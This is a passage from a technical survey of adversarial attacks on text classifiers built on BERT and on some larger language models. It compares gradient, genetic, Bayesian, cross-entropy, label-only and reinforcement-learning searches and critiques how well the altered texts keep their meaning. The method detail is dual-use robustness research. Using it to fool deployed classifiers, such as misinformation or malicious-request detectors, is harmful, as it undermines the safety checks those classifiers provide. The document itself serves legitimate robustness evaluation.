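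Sooksatra and colleagues' autoencoder is also too inaccurate for the results to be much evidence about robustness. Before any attack, it turned a story about American cyclists winning Olympic medals into one about Australian and Indian cricket. They accepted this because both stories are in the Sports category. A fair test of the value of gradients would run both methods on OPTIMUS with the same starting vectors and penalties, so that they differed only in how the attacker obtained the gradient.

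### Transfer to classifiers the attacker can't inspect

An attacker without access to the target's gradients can compute gradients on a substitute model. GBDA suits this approach because it produces a distribution of texts, from which the attacker can keep drawing until one fools the target. In the transfer experiments in the table above, the attacker drew up to 1,000 texts per original and needed only BERT's predicted labels. GBDA left BERT with lower accuracy than TextFooler and BERT-Attack, two word-level searches that use class probabilities, and needed fewer queries. On IMDB, BERT-Attack needed 454 queries and GBDA needed 116.

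These query counts do not include the 1,000 forward and backward passes on the substitute. They also depend on a good substitute, which here was GPT-2 fine-tuned for the same task. An outsider attacking a commercial service might have to train a substitute on different data.

On Yelp, the transferred attack unexpectedly did better than the white-box attack, reducing BERT's accuracy to 2.6% instead of 4.7%. This is probably because it drew up to 1,000 texts instead of 100 and, as its lower similarity suggests, allowed larger changes.

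Results are weaker when the attacker transfers a finished text instead of a distribution. Hou and colleagues generated texts against each of three SST-2 classifiers and tested them on the other two. TextGrad's success rate fell from 93–96% on the original classifier to 50–65% on the others. They say TextGrad transfers better than the other attacks in nearly all cases, but in their results it came first in only one of the six pairings. The greedy search or BAE-R did slightly better in the other five.

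### Measured and structural comparisons

In the table, a "pass" means one forward and one backward pass.

| Attack | Access needed | What it optimises | Bias or noise | Possible edits | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | White-box | A sequence of swaps | Straight-line estimates | Character edits or word swaps | About $br$ passes |
| TextGrad | White-box | Probabilities of positions and candidates | Straight-line estimates, some sampling noise | Token swaps from a list, up to a limit | 400 passes per start |
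| GBDA | White-box | A table of token probabilities | Bias from mixed embeddings, some sampling noise | Any one-for-one token swaps | 1,000 passes and up to 100 samples |
| GBDA by transfer | Labels, plus a white-box substitute | The same table, on the substitute | The same, plus differences between classifiers | The same | 1,000 passes on the substitute and up to 1,000 queries |
| S2B2-Attack | Class probabilities | The mean of a latent Gaussian | Sampling noise | Rewriting the whole text | Up to 1,000 queries |

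Hou and colleagues tested HotFlip, TextGrad and GBDA on the same classifiers and datasets. The comparison isn't quite equal, because they limited the other attacks to changing 25% of the words, while GBDA has only its soft penalties. On SST-2, TextGrad took 3.65 seconds per text, GBDA took 11.44, and TextFooler, which uses no gradients, took 1.03.

The row for S2B2-Attack compares only the structure of the attacks, because Moraffah and Liu did not test a gradient-based attack. The nearest measured comparison is on image segmentation, where Zinkovich and colleagues found that SPARTA, which does not use gradients, usually did better than GBDA.

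Recent tests on text classifiers have mostly used simpler gradient attacks. A2T and its variant A2T-MLM use the gradient to decide which words to replace first, and then try substitutes. *WADBERT* (2026) tested A2T-MLM and four black-box attacks on a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests, and found that the detector had limited robustness to A2T-MLM. But Singh and colleagues found that A2T was slightly weaker than the query-based attack BAE, and that their own evolutionary search was stronger than both. Their search made six to eight times as many queries as A2T, so the main benefit of using the gradient in this case was that it required fewer queries.

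*PivotAttack* (2026), a study of attacks that use only the classifier's predicted labels, still names HotFlip, GBDA and TextGrad as the main white-box methods. There appears to be no test of GBDA or TextGrad on text classifiers from 2025 or 2026, so their published success rates come from classifiers built on models released between 2018 and 2020.

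## Comparison with attacks that search over words and paraphrases

Most attacks on text classifiers do not estimate a gradient. They submit reworded texts and choose the next ones by comparing the classifier's outputs, which are either class probabilities, as in S2B2-Attack, or only predicted labels. Because they need only these outputs, they are closer competitors to NES than white-box attacks are.

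Suppose a positive review contains the phrase "tasty food and friendly staff". The attacker may replace "tasty" with "delicious" and "friendly" with "kind", and the losses are the same as in the earlier example with these words:

| Text | Probability of positive | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| tasty food and friendly staff | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| delicious food and friendly staff | 0.82 | 1.50 |
| tasty food and kind staff | 0.77 | 1.20 |
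| delicious food and kind staff | 0.45 | 0 |

### Greedy search

TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2020, first deletes each word in turn and submits the remaining text to the classifier. Suppose the probability of positive drops to 0.70 without "friendly" and to 0.75 without "tasty", and hardly changes without the other words. The attack then tries substitutes for "friendly", the most important word. "Kind" lowers the probability to 0.77, so the attack keeps it, but the label is still positive, so the attack moves on to "tasty". Replacing "tasty" with "delicious" changes the label to negative. The attack uses five queries for the deletions and two for the replacements.

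A text with 20 words and ten substitutes per word takes at most $20 + 200 = 220$ queries, even though there are $11^{20}$ possible texts. The search needs so few queries because it judges each word more or less on its own. If "kind" and "delicious" worked only together, a greedy search that keeps a swap only when it lowers the probability would reject both.

On long texts, the ranking alone takes many queries, one for each word. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, use fewer queries by deleting one sentence at a time to find the most important one, then testing single words only within that sentence. For a review with ten sentences of 20 words, finding the first word to change takes 30 queries instead of 200. The overall reduction is smaller, since the attack must also test synonyms and usually find several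 words to change.

Against a DistilBERT classifier of IMDB reviews, the sentence-level method with three-way splits needed 362 queries on average and had a 98% success rate, compared with 425 queries and 99% for plain greedy ranking. The paper's headline drop from 484 to 362 queries is measured against a weaker baseline that repeatedly halves the text. The same method needed 25% fewer queries than greedy ranking against GPT-2 but 6% more against Llama 3. These averages include only successful attacks.

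### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of complete texts. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, start with 60 edited copies of the original. In each generation they score every text by the classifier's probability for the wrong label they are targeting, and choose pairs of parents with probability proportional to the scores. A child takes each word at random from one of its two parents. If the parents are "delicious food and friendly staff" and "tasty food and kind staff", a quarter of their children will contain both replacements and fool the classifier.

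Each child also gets one mutation. The attack picks a word at random, finds up to eight near-synonyms, keeps the four that best fit the context according to a language model, and replaces the word with the one that gives the wrong label the highest classifier score. Each mutation is therefore a small greedy search. The best text of each generation passes to the next generation unchanged.

Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies both draw a population, score it and favour the better members. A genetic algorithm keeps the better texts and builds the next generation from them, whereas NES discards all its samples after each update and keeps only the parameters of the distribution, such as the mean of the Gaussian. A genetic population can therefore hold two unrelated rewordings that both look promising, while a single Gaussian has only one centre. However, NES doesn't need a rule for combining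 two texts. Such rules are hard to write for paraphrases with different structures, because taking alternate words from two differently built sentences usually produces nonsense.

Alzantot and colleagues fooled an older type of sentiment classifier, an LSTM, on 97% of IMDB reviews while changing 14.7% of the words on average. Applying the mutation step greedily, without a population, succeeded on only 52%. They don't report query counts, but under their settings a text that goes through all 20 generations would need roughly 5,000 to 6,000 queries. The greedy baseline probably used far fewer, so some of the 45-point gap may come from the full attack's extra attempts.

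*Fraud's Bargain Attack* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2023) edits one text through a random sequence of insertions, replacements and deletions. A Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts or rejects each edited version with a probability that depends on its quality. The attacker fixes in advance how edits are proposed and how quality is measured, so the sampler does not learn a distribution from the results.

### Bayesian optimisation

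Greedy and genetic searches make little use of old queries. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the texts queried so far and their losses, then uses it to predict the loss of texts not yet tried. In the example, the attacker has seen losses of 2.20 for the original, 1.50 with "delicious" and 1.20 with "kind". A model that assumes the effects add up predicts $2.20 - 0.70 - 1.00 = 0.50$ for the text with both. This is lower than any loss seen so far, so the attacker queries that text next and gets a true loss of 0.

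The model also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A common rule is to choose the text with the largest expected improvement,

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\ L_{\text{best}} - L(x)\}\right]$$

where $L_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest loss found so far. Say this is 1.20. A text with a predicted loss of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an expected improvement of 0.10. One with a worse prediction of 1.30 but a standard deviation of 0.8 has an expected improvement of 0.27, so the attacker would query the second text. NES has nothing like this. It draws its next samples from the current distribution, however much or little it already knows about that region.

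Lee and colleagues applied this approach to text in 2022 with BBA, the Bayesian attack that did well compared with TextGrad on AG News. It suits small query budgets best, because the attacker's own computation replaces some of the queries. The model takes longer to fit as results accumulate.

### The cross-entropy attack

The closest relative of NES among these methods is the attack that Ni, Gong and Liu (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Attacks to Language Models via Rare Event Simulation*, describe. Like GBDA, it learns a table of probabilities, with one row for each word. The substitutes in a row must appear both among a masked language model's suggestions and in a thesaurus, and all start with equal probability. Each iteration has three steps:

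1. Draw 100 texts from the table.
2. Submit them to the classifier and score them.
3. Keep the best half, and set each word's new probability to its share among the texts kept.

After at most 50 iterations, the attack outputs the most probable word in each position. A full run therefore takes 5,000 queries.

The score for a classifier with $K$ labels is

$$f(x) = \left(1 - \max\left\{p_y(x),\ \tfrac{1}{K}\right\}\right)\mathrm{Sim}(x_0, x)$$

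where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is the similarity to the original. The cut-off at $1/K$ works like the margin loss's cut-off at zero, because a correct label with a probability below $1/K$ can't be the most probable one. With two labels the two cut-offs coincide. With four, a text can already be misclassified when the correct label has a probability of 0.4, but the cross-entropy score keeps rewarding reductions until it reaches 0.25.

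In the example, both replacements start with a probability of 0.5, so the four texts are equally common among the samples. If we ignore the small differences in similarity, the best half consists of the two texts with "kind". The probability of "kind" therefore rises to 1, and that of "delicious" stays at 0.5. In the next iteration, the best half contains only texts with both replacements, so the search ends.

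NES would use the same samples differently. The table shows how much weight each text gets in the first update.

| Text | Share in the cross-entropy refit | NES weight (loss minus mean loss) |
|---|---|---|
| original | 0 | +0.975 |
| "delicious" only | 0 | +0.275 |
| "kind" only | 1/2 | −0.025 |
| both | 1/2 | −1.225 |

In the refit, the text with "kind" as its only replacement has as much influence as the text that fools the classifier. In NES, it has almost no influence because its loss is close to the average, and the successful text has by far the most. The derivative is −0.95 for the probability of "delicious", as before, and −1.25 for that of "kind". A step with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise the two probabilities to 0.595 and 0.625, so NES moves slowly towards both replacements at once.

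The two methods are more alike than this suggests. If $\pi_{ij}$ is the probability of word $j$ in position $i$, and each sample $h$ has a weight $w_h$ that is larger for better texts, a natural-gradient step on the table is

$$\pi_{ij} \leftarrow \pi_{ij} + \eta \sum_h w_h\left(\mathbf{1}[x_{hi} = j] - \pi_{ij}\right)$$

The cross-entropy update is a natural-gradient step with very coarse rank-based weights and the largest sensible learning rate. Each text in the best half gets an equal weight, with the weights summing to one, and the others get zero. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 1, the old probability cancels, leaving only the share among the best texts.

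Such a large step has drawbacks. A word missing from the best half gets a probability of zero and can never return. The probabilities of words that don't affect the score also drift, because each refit copies the random composition of about 50 texts. For a neutral word, this reduces the expected value of $\pi(1-\pi)$ by about 2% per iteration, so only 36% of the initial variation remains after 50 iterations. The usual remedy is a learning rate below 1, which mixes the new shares with the old probabilities. Ni and colleagues' published formula doesn't include one.

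Keeping only the best half also wastes information when the loss is well behaved. On a Gaussian, the equivalent update moves the mean to the average of the best samples. For a linear loss in 32 dimensions with 20 samples, that step has a cosine of about 0.40 with the true gradient, compared with 0.61 for NES with a good baseline. But the step is long enough that its component in the right direction is about 0.77 when $\sigma = 1$, so two or three refits could move the mean as far in that direction as S2B2-Attack's published settings allow in its whole search. Ignoring the size of the losses also helps when one badly decoded text has an extreme loss, which could dominate the NES estimate.

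### Results of the cross-entropy attack

The table gives success rates for attacks that use class probabilities, followed in brackets by the share of words changed. PSO (particle swarm optimisation) is another population search. The Reversible Jump Attack is a random sampler that also varies the number of words it changes.

| Attack | AG News | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy attack | 98.0% (11.0%) | 96.5% (10.1%) | 100% (5.6%) |
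| Reversible Jump Attack | 95.1% (11.1%) | 96.4% (15.3%) | 92.1% (5.9%) |
| PSO | 93.4% (21.6%) | 96.6% (17.2%) | 99.1% (6.3%) |
| TextFooler | 89.3% (21.6%) | 90.4% (15.3%) | 96.3% (5.6%) |

The cross-entropy attack has the highest or nearly the highest success rate throughout the table, and it usually makes fewer changes on the shorter texts. The differences in success are small on SST-2, and the attacks use different lists of substitutes, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of refitting a distribution. Ni and colleagues ran a better test in an ablation, where they gave PSO and a reversible-jump sampler the same objective as their own attack. The cross-entropy update still had the highest success rate against a small AG News classifier.

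They report running times but no query counts. The times are hard to interpret because the attack took longer on a dataset of short emotional messages (7.1 seconds per text) than on IMDB reviews (3.2 seconds per review).

With only labels, success fell to 36.9% on AG News, 47.4% on SST-2 and 76.0% on IMDB. Every text that fails then scores zero, so the scores can't show which half is better until a sample fools the classifier. The label-only version succeeded on 37.8% of AG News stories against the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and 36.5% against Gemma 2, similar to its result on the older classifier.

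These results are not evidence that the cross-entropy attack is stronger than S2B2-Attack, whose success rate on AG News was 81.2%. The AG News classifier that Ni and colleagues list as BERT is a compressed RoBERTa model, and their attack only swaps words. Running both kinds of update on the same table with the same queries would be an easy way to compare them, but nobody appears to have published that experiment.

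### Searching with labels alone

Attacks that see only the predicted label usually start from a text that already fools the classifier and work back towards the original. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) first replaces the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label changes. For the example, this might produce "delicious grub and kind crew". The attack then restores original words one at a time, each time choosing the word that makes the text most similar to the original while keeping the wrong label. It can restore "food" and "staff", but restoring "tasty" or "friendly" would change the label back to positive. The result is "delicious food and kind staff", the same text that the greedy search reached by starting from the original.

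LeapAttack, an earlier method by Ye and colleagues, starts in the same way but then estimates a gradient. It moves the text close to the decision boundary, where small changes can flip the label, and uses random samples to find a good direction. The general form of such an estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $s_i$ is $+1$ if the sample with noise $\varepsilon_i$ fools the classifier and $-1$ if it doesn't. This is the NES formula with the label in place of the loss. At a flat boundary in 32 dimensions, 20 samples give a cosine of about 0.54 with the true direction, not far below the 0.61 that exact losses give. Away from the boundary, all the samples have the same label, so the estimate contains no information. Text makes the label-only estimate less accurate than this calculation suggests, because the attacker has to turn each vector back into real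 words.

HQA-Attack also computes a direction, but not from labels. For each word that is still changed, it takes a substitute, samples five synonyms of it, and checks how each would affect the text's similarity to the original. If $v$ is the word vector of the current substitute, with similarity $s$, and $v_j$ and $s_j$ belong to synonym $j$, the direction is

$$u = \sum_j \frac{s_j - s}{\sum_l |s_l - s|}\,(v_j - v)$$

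Suppose the text with "kind" has a similarity of 0.80. "Welcoming" would raise it to 0.90 and "gentle" would lower it to 0.75. With only these two synonyms, the weights are $+0.67$ and $-0.33$, so the direction points towards "welcoming" and away from "gentle". The attack then picks the synonym that best matches this direction and still fools the classifier. The attacker computes the similarities without the classifier and uses the classifier's labels only to check that the text is still misclassified.

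With 1,000 queries per text and no limit on edits, BERT's accuracy fell to between 0.1% and 2.8% on five datasets. Every attack in the comparison had the same result because they share the random starting step, but the quality of their final texts differed. On AG News, HQA-Attack changed 11.0% of the words and had a similarity score of 0.74, while LeapAttack changed 16.1% and had a score of 0.63. A success rate close to 100% is therefore easy for this kind of attack to reach when there is no limit on how much of the text it may change.

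### Chaining existing attacks

In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) limit every attack they compare to 1,000 queries and to changing at most 10% of the words. They also require the new text to have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original. Under these rules, HQA-Attack succeeded against DistilBERT on 32.5% of AG News stories.

OASIS runs three label-only attacks in a fixed order: HQA-Attack, VIWHard, then TextHacker. If one fails, the next starts from the original text with the rest of the 1,000 queries. The idea is that different attacks succeed on different texts, so the best sequence needn't consist of the three strongest attacks.

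Chen and colleagues chose the sequence once, using 100 movie-review sentences and a local BERT classifier, and reused it everywhere else. They used a genetic algorithm to find it because they considered testing every sequence impractical. But seven attacks give only $7 \times 6 \times 5 = 210$ sequences of three, and their settings allow up to 330 evaluations, so the genetic algorithm may not have saved any evaluations.

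The table shows success rates at the same query budget and edit limits. LimeAttack estimates which words matter by fitting a simple local model to the labels.

| Classifier | Dataset | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | LimeAttack | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | SST-2 | 18.7% | 43.8% | 31.6% | 44.8% |
| DistilBERT | AG News | 15.4% | 32.5% | 12.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | SST-2 | 35.4% | 37.5% | 22.9% | 42.0% |
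| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | AG News | 40.1% | 40.4% | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5, no fine-tuning | SST-2 | 34.6% | 18.5% | 47.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5, no fine-tuning | AG News | 31.6% | 19.3% | 53.6% | 60.4% |

The sequence is usually only modestly better than the best single attack, but the best single attack changes from one classifier to another. HQA-Attack is the strongest of the three against fine-tuned classifiers and the weakest against Qwen2.5 without fine-tuning. Using the sequence partly protects an attacker who doesn't know the target well from choosing a weak attack.

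### A policy that learns across texts

OASIS reuses only the order of its attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, reuse what they have learned about the classifier itself. They train a neural network, the policy, that reads a text and gives a probability to every possible replacement in each position. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $r$ is the drop in the correct label's probability, training maximises

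$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim A_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x', x)\right]$$

The outer average is over many original texts $x$, and the inner average is over the rewordings $x'$ of each text. The gradient comes from the same score-function estimator as in NES, with one rewording per original in each batch.

S2B2-Attack's mean is a displacement from one review's latent vector, and the attacker discards it before moving on to the next review, whereas the policy's weights map any text to a promising replacement. If the classifier tends to give "kind" less positive scores than "friendly", a policy can learn this once, while NES has to find it again for every review. But the policy must also learn when the rule fails. Suppose the swap lowers the loss by 1.0 in one review and raises it by 0.4 in another. A policy that ignored context would learn an average benefit of 0.3 and choose the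 swap in both, while NES, fitted to the second review alone, would avoid it there.

For a new text, RL-ATTACK ranks the words by deleting them, as TextFooler does. It then tries up to 40 of the policy's suggestions for each of the three most important positions, keeping those that reduce the probability of the correct label most. The table shows results for natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, and the attacker may edit only the second. Each cell gives BERT's accuracy after the attack and the average number of queries.

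| Attack | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | 2.03%, 13 queries | 0.90%, 15 queries | 0.80%, 16 queries |
| The same attack, untrained | 5.73%, 18 queries | 3.00%, 14 queries | 2.10%, 32 queries |
| TextFooler | 4.00%, 60 queries | 9.60%, 78 queries | 8.30%, 86 queries |

The untrained version, which takes its suggestions from ordinary BERT, comes close to the trained one, so training explains only part of the result. Training helps most clearly on the last dataset, where it halves the number of queries.

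The query counts leave out training, because Chen and colleagues expect attackers to train against cheap local models. In these experiments, though, the policy was trained against the same classifiers it later attacked. On SNLI, training saves five queries per text, so if it took 100,000 queries, the attacker would have to attack 20,000 texts to break even. A policy therefore makes more sense for someone testing one classifier on many texts than for someone with a single review. A policy could also supply the starting distribution for NES, much as *NATTACK* uses a network to provide a starting mean.

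RL-ATTACK can also make a wider range of edits than TextFooler, which only substitutes similar words. In one published example, RL-ATTACK replaced a full stop with the letter "g", turning "people." into "peopleg". The reward in these experiments contained no similarity term, and the attack does not require the text to be grammatical. Its low query counts are therefore not a fair measure of how quickly an attacker could find an acceptable paraphrase.

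### Query counts

Query counts from different papers are rarely comparable, even for the same attack. TextFooler needs 60 queries on SNLI, where the editable sentence has about nine words, but Moraffah and Liu cite figures of 1,130 and 750 for it. They compare these figures with S2B2-Attack's maximum of 1,000. The comparison shows that 1,000 queries is an ordinary number for an attack that uses class probabilities, but not that S2B2-Attack is more efficient. As published, S2B2-Attack always uses all 1,000 queries, which is between the two TextFooler figures. The two attacks also make different kinds of edits, and a lower count means little unless the success rates are similar.

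Comparisons are more informative when several attacks get the same number of queries on the same classifier. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 100 queries per text against BERT. The MR dataset consists of short movie-review sentences.

| Attack | Feedback | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Class probabilities | 47.1% | 18.8% | 14.8% | 7.1% |
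| BBA | Class probabilities | 61.7% | 40.5% | 44.0% | 45.4% |
| LeapAttack | Label | 63.1% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 26.1% |
| HQA-Attack | Label | 61.4% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 27.8% |

TextFooler does badly on IMDB because it runs out of queries before it finishes ranking the words of an average review. BBA uses the same feedback but fits a model to the results, and it succeeds on six times as many reviews. Fitting a model helps when queries are so few, and how an attack uses its feedback can matter more than how much feedback it gets.

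Liu and colleagues limit their attack to changing 15% of the words but don't state whether the other attacks had the same limit. The low rates for LeapAttack and HQA-Attack suggest that they did, since both can fool BERT on nearly every text without one. SEP-Attack succeeded on 58.8% to 99.1% of texts with only 10 queries, but that count excludes the work of preparing its candidates on four substitute classifiers.

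### When search should beat NES

An attacker has little reason to learn a distribution when there are few positions and short lists of substitutes. Testing all four versions of "tasty food and friendly staff" takes three queries, fewer than any of the methods above would use. Three positions with four substitutes each give $5^3 = 125$ texts, which take about as many queries to test as six iterations of S2B2-Attack. Testing every text also proves whether an adversarial text exists within the rules, which no sampling method can do.

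Greedy search remains better on longer texts if each word's effect hardly depends on the other words. For example, if a sentence has 20 words with one substitute each, testing the swaps one at a time takes 20 queries and measures every effect exactly. A score-function estimate from 20 sampled texts has an error about as large as each word's effect, according to the earlier calculation for such a sentence.

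Strong interactions reverse this. Suppose "delicious" alone gave a loss of 2.25, "kind" alone gave 2.30, and the two together still gave 0. Each swap alone would raise the loss, so a greedy search would stop at the original. With both probabilities at 0.5, the expected loss falls by about 1.1 per unit increase in either one, so NES would move towards the pair. A genetic algorithm or the cross-entropy attack could also find the pair, so the example supports sampling several changes at once, not NES in particular.

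NES is easier to justify when the attacker wants to rephrase the whole sentence. The attacker then has no list of word positions to rank and cannot list every paraphrase. A search can still generate a batch of paraphrases and keep the best, as MAYA does, but the rejected ones do little to guide it. In a latent space, NES can use every failed sample, because the sample's loss gives some evidence of which side of the mean is worse.

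How much information depends on how smooth the loss is. If a straight-line trend explains a share $R^2$ of the variation in loss between samples, the cosine between the NES estimate and the true gradient is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + d/(nR^2)}}$$

for $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions. With 20 samples in 32 dimensions, this is 0.62 for a perfectly linear loss but only 0.17 if the trend explains 5% of the variation. In a space that rough, most of each step is noise, and best-of-1,000 sampling might do just as well.

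## Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

An attack's success rate counts every altered text that the classifier labels differently from the original, including texts whose correct label has changed. If a rewording turns a positive review into a negative one, the classifier is right to label it negative, and the attack has not exposed a weakness.

Even a few texts whose true sentiment has changed can dominate the results. Suppose a decoder changes the true sentiment in only 10% of its samples. The classifier correctly gives the new label for 95% of those, and wrongly changes its answer for 5% of the others. Then 9.5% of all samples are false successes and 4.5% are real ones, so only 32% of the apparent successes are adversarial. If the classifier makes errors on only 1% of each group, the figure drops to 8%. An unchecked success rate therefore becomes less informative as the classifier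 improves. NES doesn't avoid this problem, because the margin loss is zero for both kinds of success.

The valid success rate is more useful than the success rate alone. It multiplies the success rate by the share of successes that keep their correct label. TextGrad has a success rate of 93.5% on SST-2, but annotators found that 43.5% of those successes kept their sentiment, so its valid success rate is about 41%.

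### Meaning, label and fluency

An adversarial text should keep the original's meaning, have the same correct label and read as fluent language. Each requirement can fail alone:

| Original | Altered text | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| The soup was delicious. | The cake was delicious. | Meaning |
| Close the window. | Would you mind closing the window? | Correct label, for a politeness classifier |
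| The soup was delicious. | Soup the delicious were. | Fluency |

The middle row needs a politeness classifier rather than a sentiment classifier because a review that keeps its meaning almost always keeps its sentiment. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give a similar exception in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, where changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves a question's meaning but changes the correct label for a classifier that separates modern from early modern English.

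For reviews and news, keeping the meaning is therefore a stricter requirement than keeping the correct label. Someone who only wants to count a sentiment classifier's errors could accept the sentence about cake, since its correct label is still positive. But an error on that sentence would not show that the classifier is sensitive to rephrasing, because the meaning has changed.

Edits often break more than one requirement. *Breaking BERT* (2025) starts from a message by someone "dying" for clothes that are expensive in petite sizes. Replacing "expensive" with "cheap" changes the meaning and the sentiment. Replacing "dying" with "laughing" disrupts the meaning, while a misspelling harms only the fluency.

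Morris and colleagues also ask whether a reader would suspect that the text had been altered. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" is grammatical and keeps the meaning of Shakespeare's line, but a reader would suspect that it wasn't the original.

### S2B2-Attack's published examples

Moraffah and Liu print eight of their attack's texts, four from Yelp and four from AG News. In one review, a customer complains that the quality of some chicken wings is "bad", and the attack changes this to "mediocre". This changes the meaning slightly by making the criticism milder. But the new text still calls the wings tough, greasy and too expensive for a sports bar, so negative is still the correct label and the classifier is wrong to label it positive.

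The other reviews keep their judgement. One complaint still calls the service the worst at any bar or restaurant and warns people away. Another review still describes a small shop as pleasant, its staff as helpful and its cappuccino as the finest since Italy.

The news examples are more mixed. The story about British riders is still plainly about sport, and a piece on demanding customers is still about business, although the classifier labels both World. The other two start from debatable labels. The dataset labels a story about Bangkok's canals Sci/Tech, and the classifier labels the altered version Business, but many readers would choose World for either version. The last story, labeled World, is about a popular hair stylist in a Japanese geisha district. The rewording drops the headline and mentions "professional prospects", so the classifier's choice of Business isn't unreasonable. The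 success rate counts these two texts as full successes.

The examples are surprisingly faithful, keeping nearly every detail and full names such as Tetsuo Ishihara, but Moraffah and Liu don't explain how they chose them. The typical output is probably less faithful, since OPTIMUS's reconstructions of long texts appear far from exact even without added noise.

Their other evidence on similarity and fluency comes from automatic metrics, and they report no human study, so it is unknown how many of the altered texts that fool the classifier still have the same correct label.

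### What similarity scores miss

Language models learn word vectors largely from the contexts in which words appear. "Good" and "bad" fit into the same sentences, as do "Wednesday" and "Thursday", so their vectors can be close even though swapping them changes a judgement or a fact. In one of the news stories that Singh and colleagues examined, the gradient-based attack A2T replaced "Wednesday" with "Thursday". To reduce this problem, some word-level attacks use vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart.

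The version of BERTScore in S2B2-Attack is particularly weak at detecting negation, because it only looks for matches to the original's tokens. If "the food was good" becomes "the food was not good", all four original words still have matches, and nothing has to match "not". The added word affects the score only by shifting BERT's context-dependent vectors for the other words. If this lowers each match to 0.95, the similarity is 0.95, and with a penalty weight of 1 the penalty is 0.05. If the classifier correctly labels the new sentence as negative, the margin loss is 0. The total loss is then only 0.05, so a review with the opposite meaning is scored as a nearly perfect adversarial text.

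Removing a "not" from the original leaves one token without a good match, but common words like "not" have low weights. Weakening "bad" to "mediocre" also affects mainly one match. In a 150-word review, the average word carries less than 1% of the total weight, so changing one word can alter the meaning and have almost no effect on the score.

The Universal Sentence Encoder's single vector can also fail to reflect a small change. Morris and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.78 between the encoder's similarity scores and human ratings on a standard benchmark, which leaves about 39% of the variation in the ratings unexplained. The score may be even less reliable on adversarial texts, because an attack that selects texts for both a changed label and a high similarity score will tend to find texts that the encoder scores too high.

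### When people check the texts

Alzantot and colleagues reported in 2018 that people labelled their genetic algorithm's texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. In 2020, Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). This question is stricter because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. The genetic algorithm's texts averaged 2.70 and TextFooler's averaged 3.28, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues wanted.

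Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules until people agreed that its texts kept their meaning. This required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the vectors of a word and its replacement, and at least 0.98 between the vectors of the original and altered texts. They also rejected any text with new grammatical errors. The table gives the results against BERT.

| Dataset | Success, original rules | Success, strict rules | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, strict rules |
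|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

Some convincing adversarial texts remained. Changing "film" to "films" in a review that tells readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack changed BERT's answer from negative to positive. The strict rules probably also reject many faithful rewordings, so the low success rates may understate how many real adversarial texts exist. Morris and colleagues left open how robust BERT is to faithful paraphrases. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) similarly found that most attacks of that period fooled their classifiers, but the language was often unnatural and the original label no longer fitted.

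More recent attacks have the same problem. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition to attack misinformation classifiers. One entry was BeamAttack, a word-level search that Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) later analysed in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. On fact-checking texts, it fooled a RoBERTa classifier every time, and its altered texts scored 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of how well they kept their meaning. Human judges found that only 7% kept their meaning, while 63% had changed it and 30% were nonsense. According to CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, at least two people judged each pair of original and altered texts, and a third settled disagreements.

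BeamAttack takes its replacements from a language model that predicts which words fit a gap, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. The search then favours whichever word changes the classifier's output most. In one text, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants", which is grammatical but absurd. Fazla and colleagues also suspect that deleting words produced much of the nonsense.

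Fact-checking is an especially hard test, because changing almost any content word changes the claim. The sentiment results in *LBA* are better but still not reassuring. Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered texts from each of five attacks. On short movie-review sentences, they gave the original label only 63% to 70% of the time, although the attacks' average similarity scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. On IMDB, they gave the original label 87% to 91% of the time for four attacks and 64% for the fifth.

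*LBA* gives no human accuracy on unaltered texts, so ordinary mistakes may explain part of the shortfall. With only 50 texts per attack, the differences between attacks on the short sentences are also within the margin of error. The IMDB attack that did worst is still a reason to doubt S2B2-Attack, because its texts had an average similarity of 0.85, while S2B2-Attack's had only 0.65 against BERT on the same dataset. The scores aren't directly comparable, since a good paraphrase can change far more words than a synonym attack, but a score of 0.65 is no assurance that a text keeps its label.

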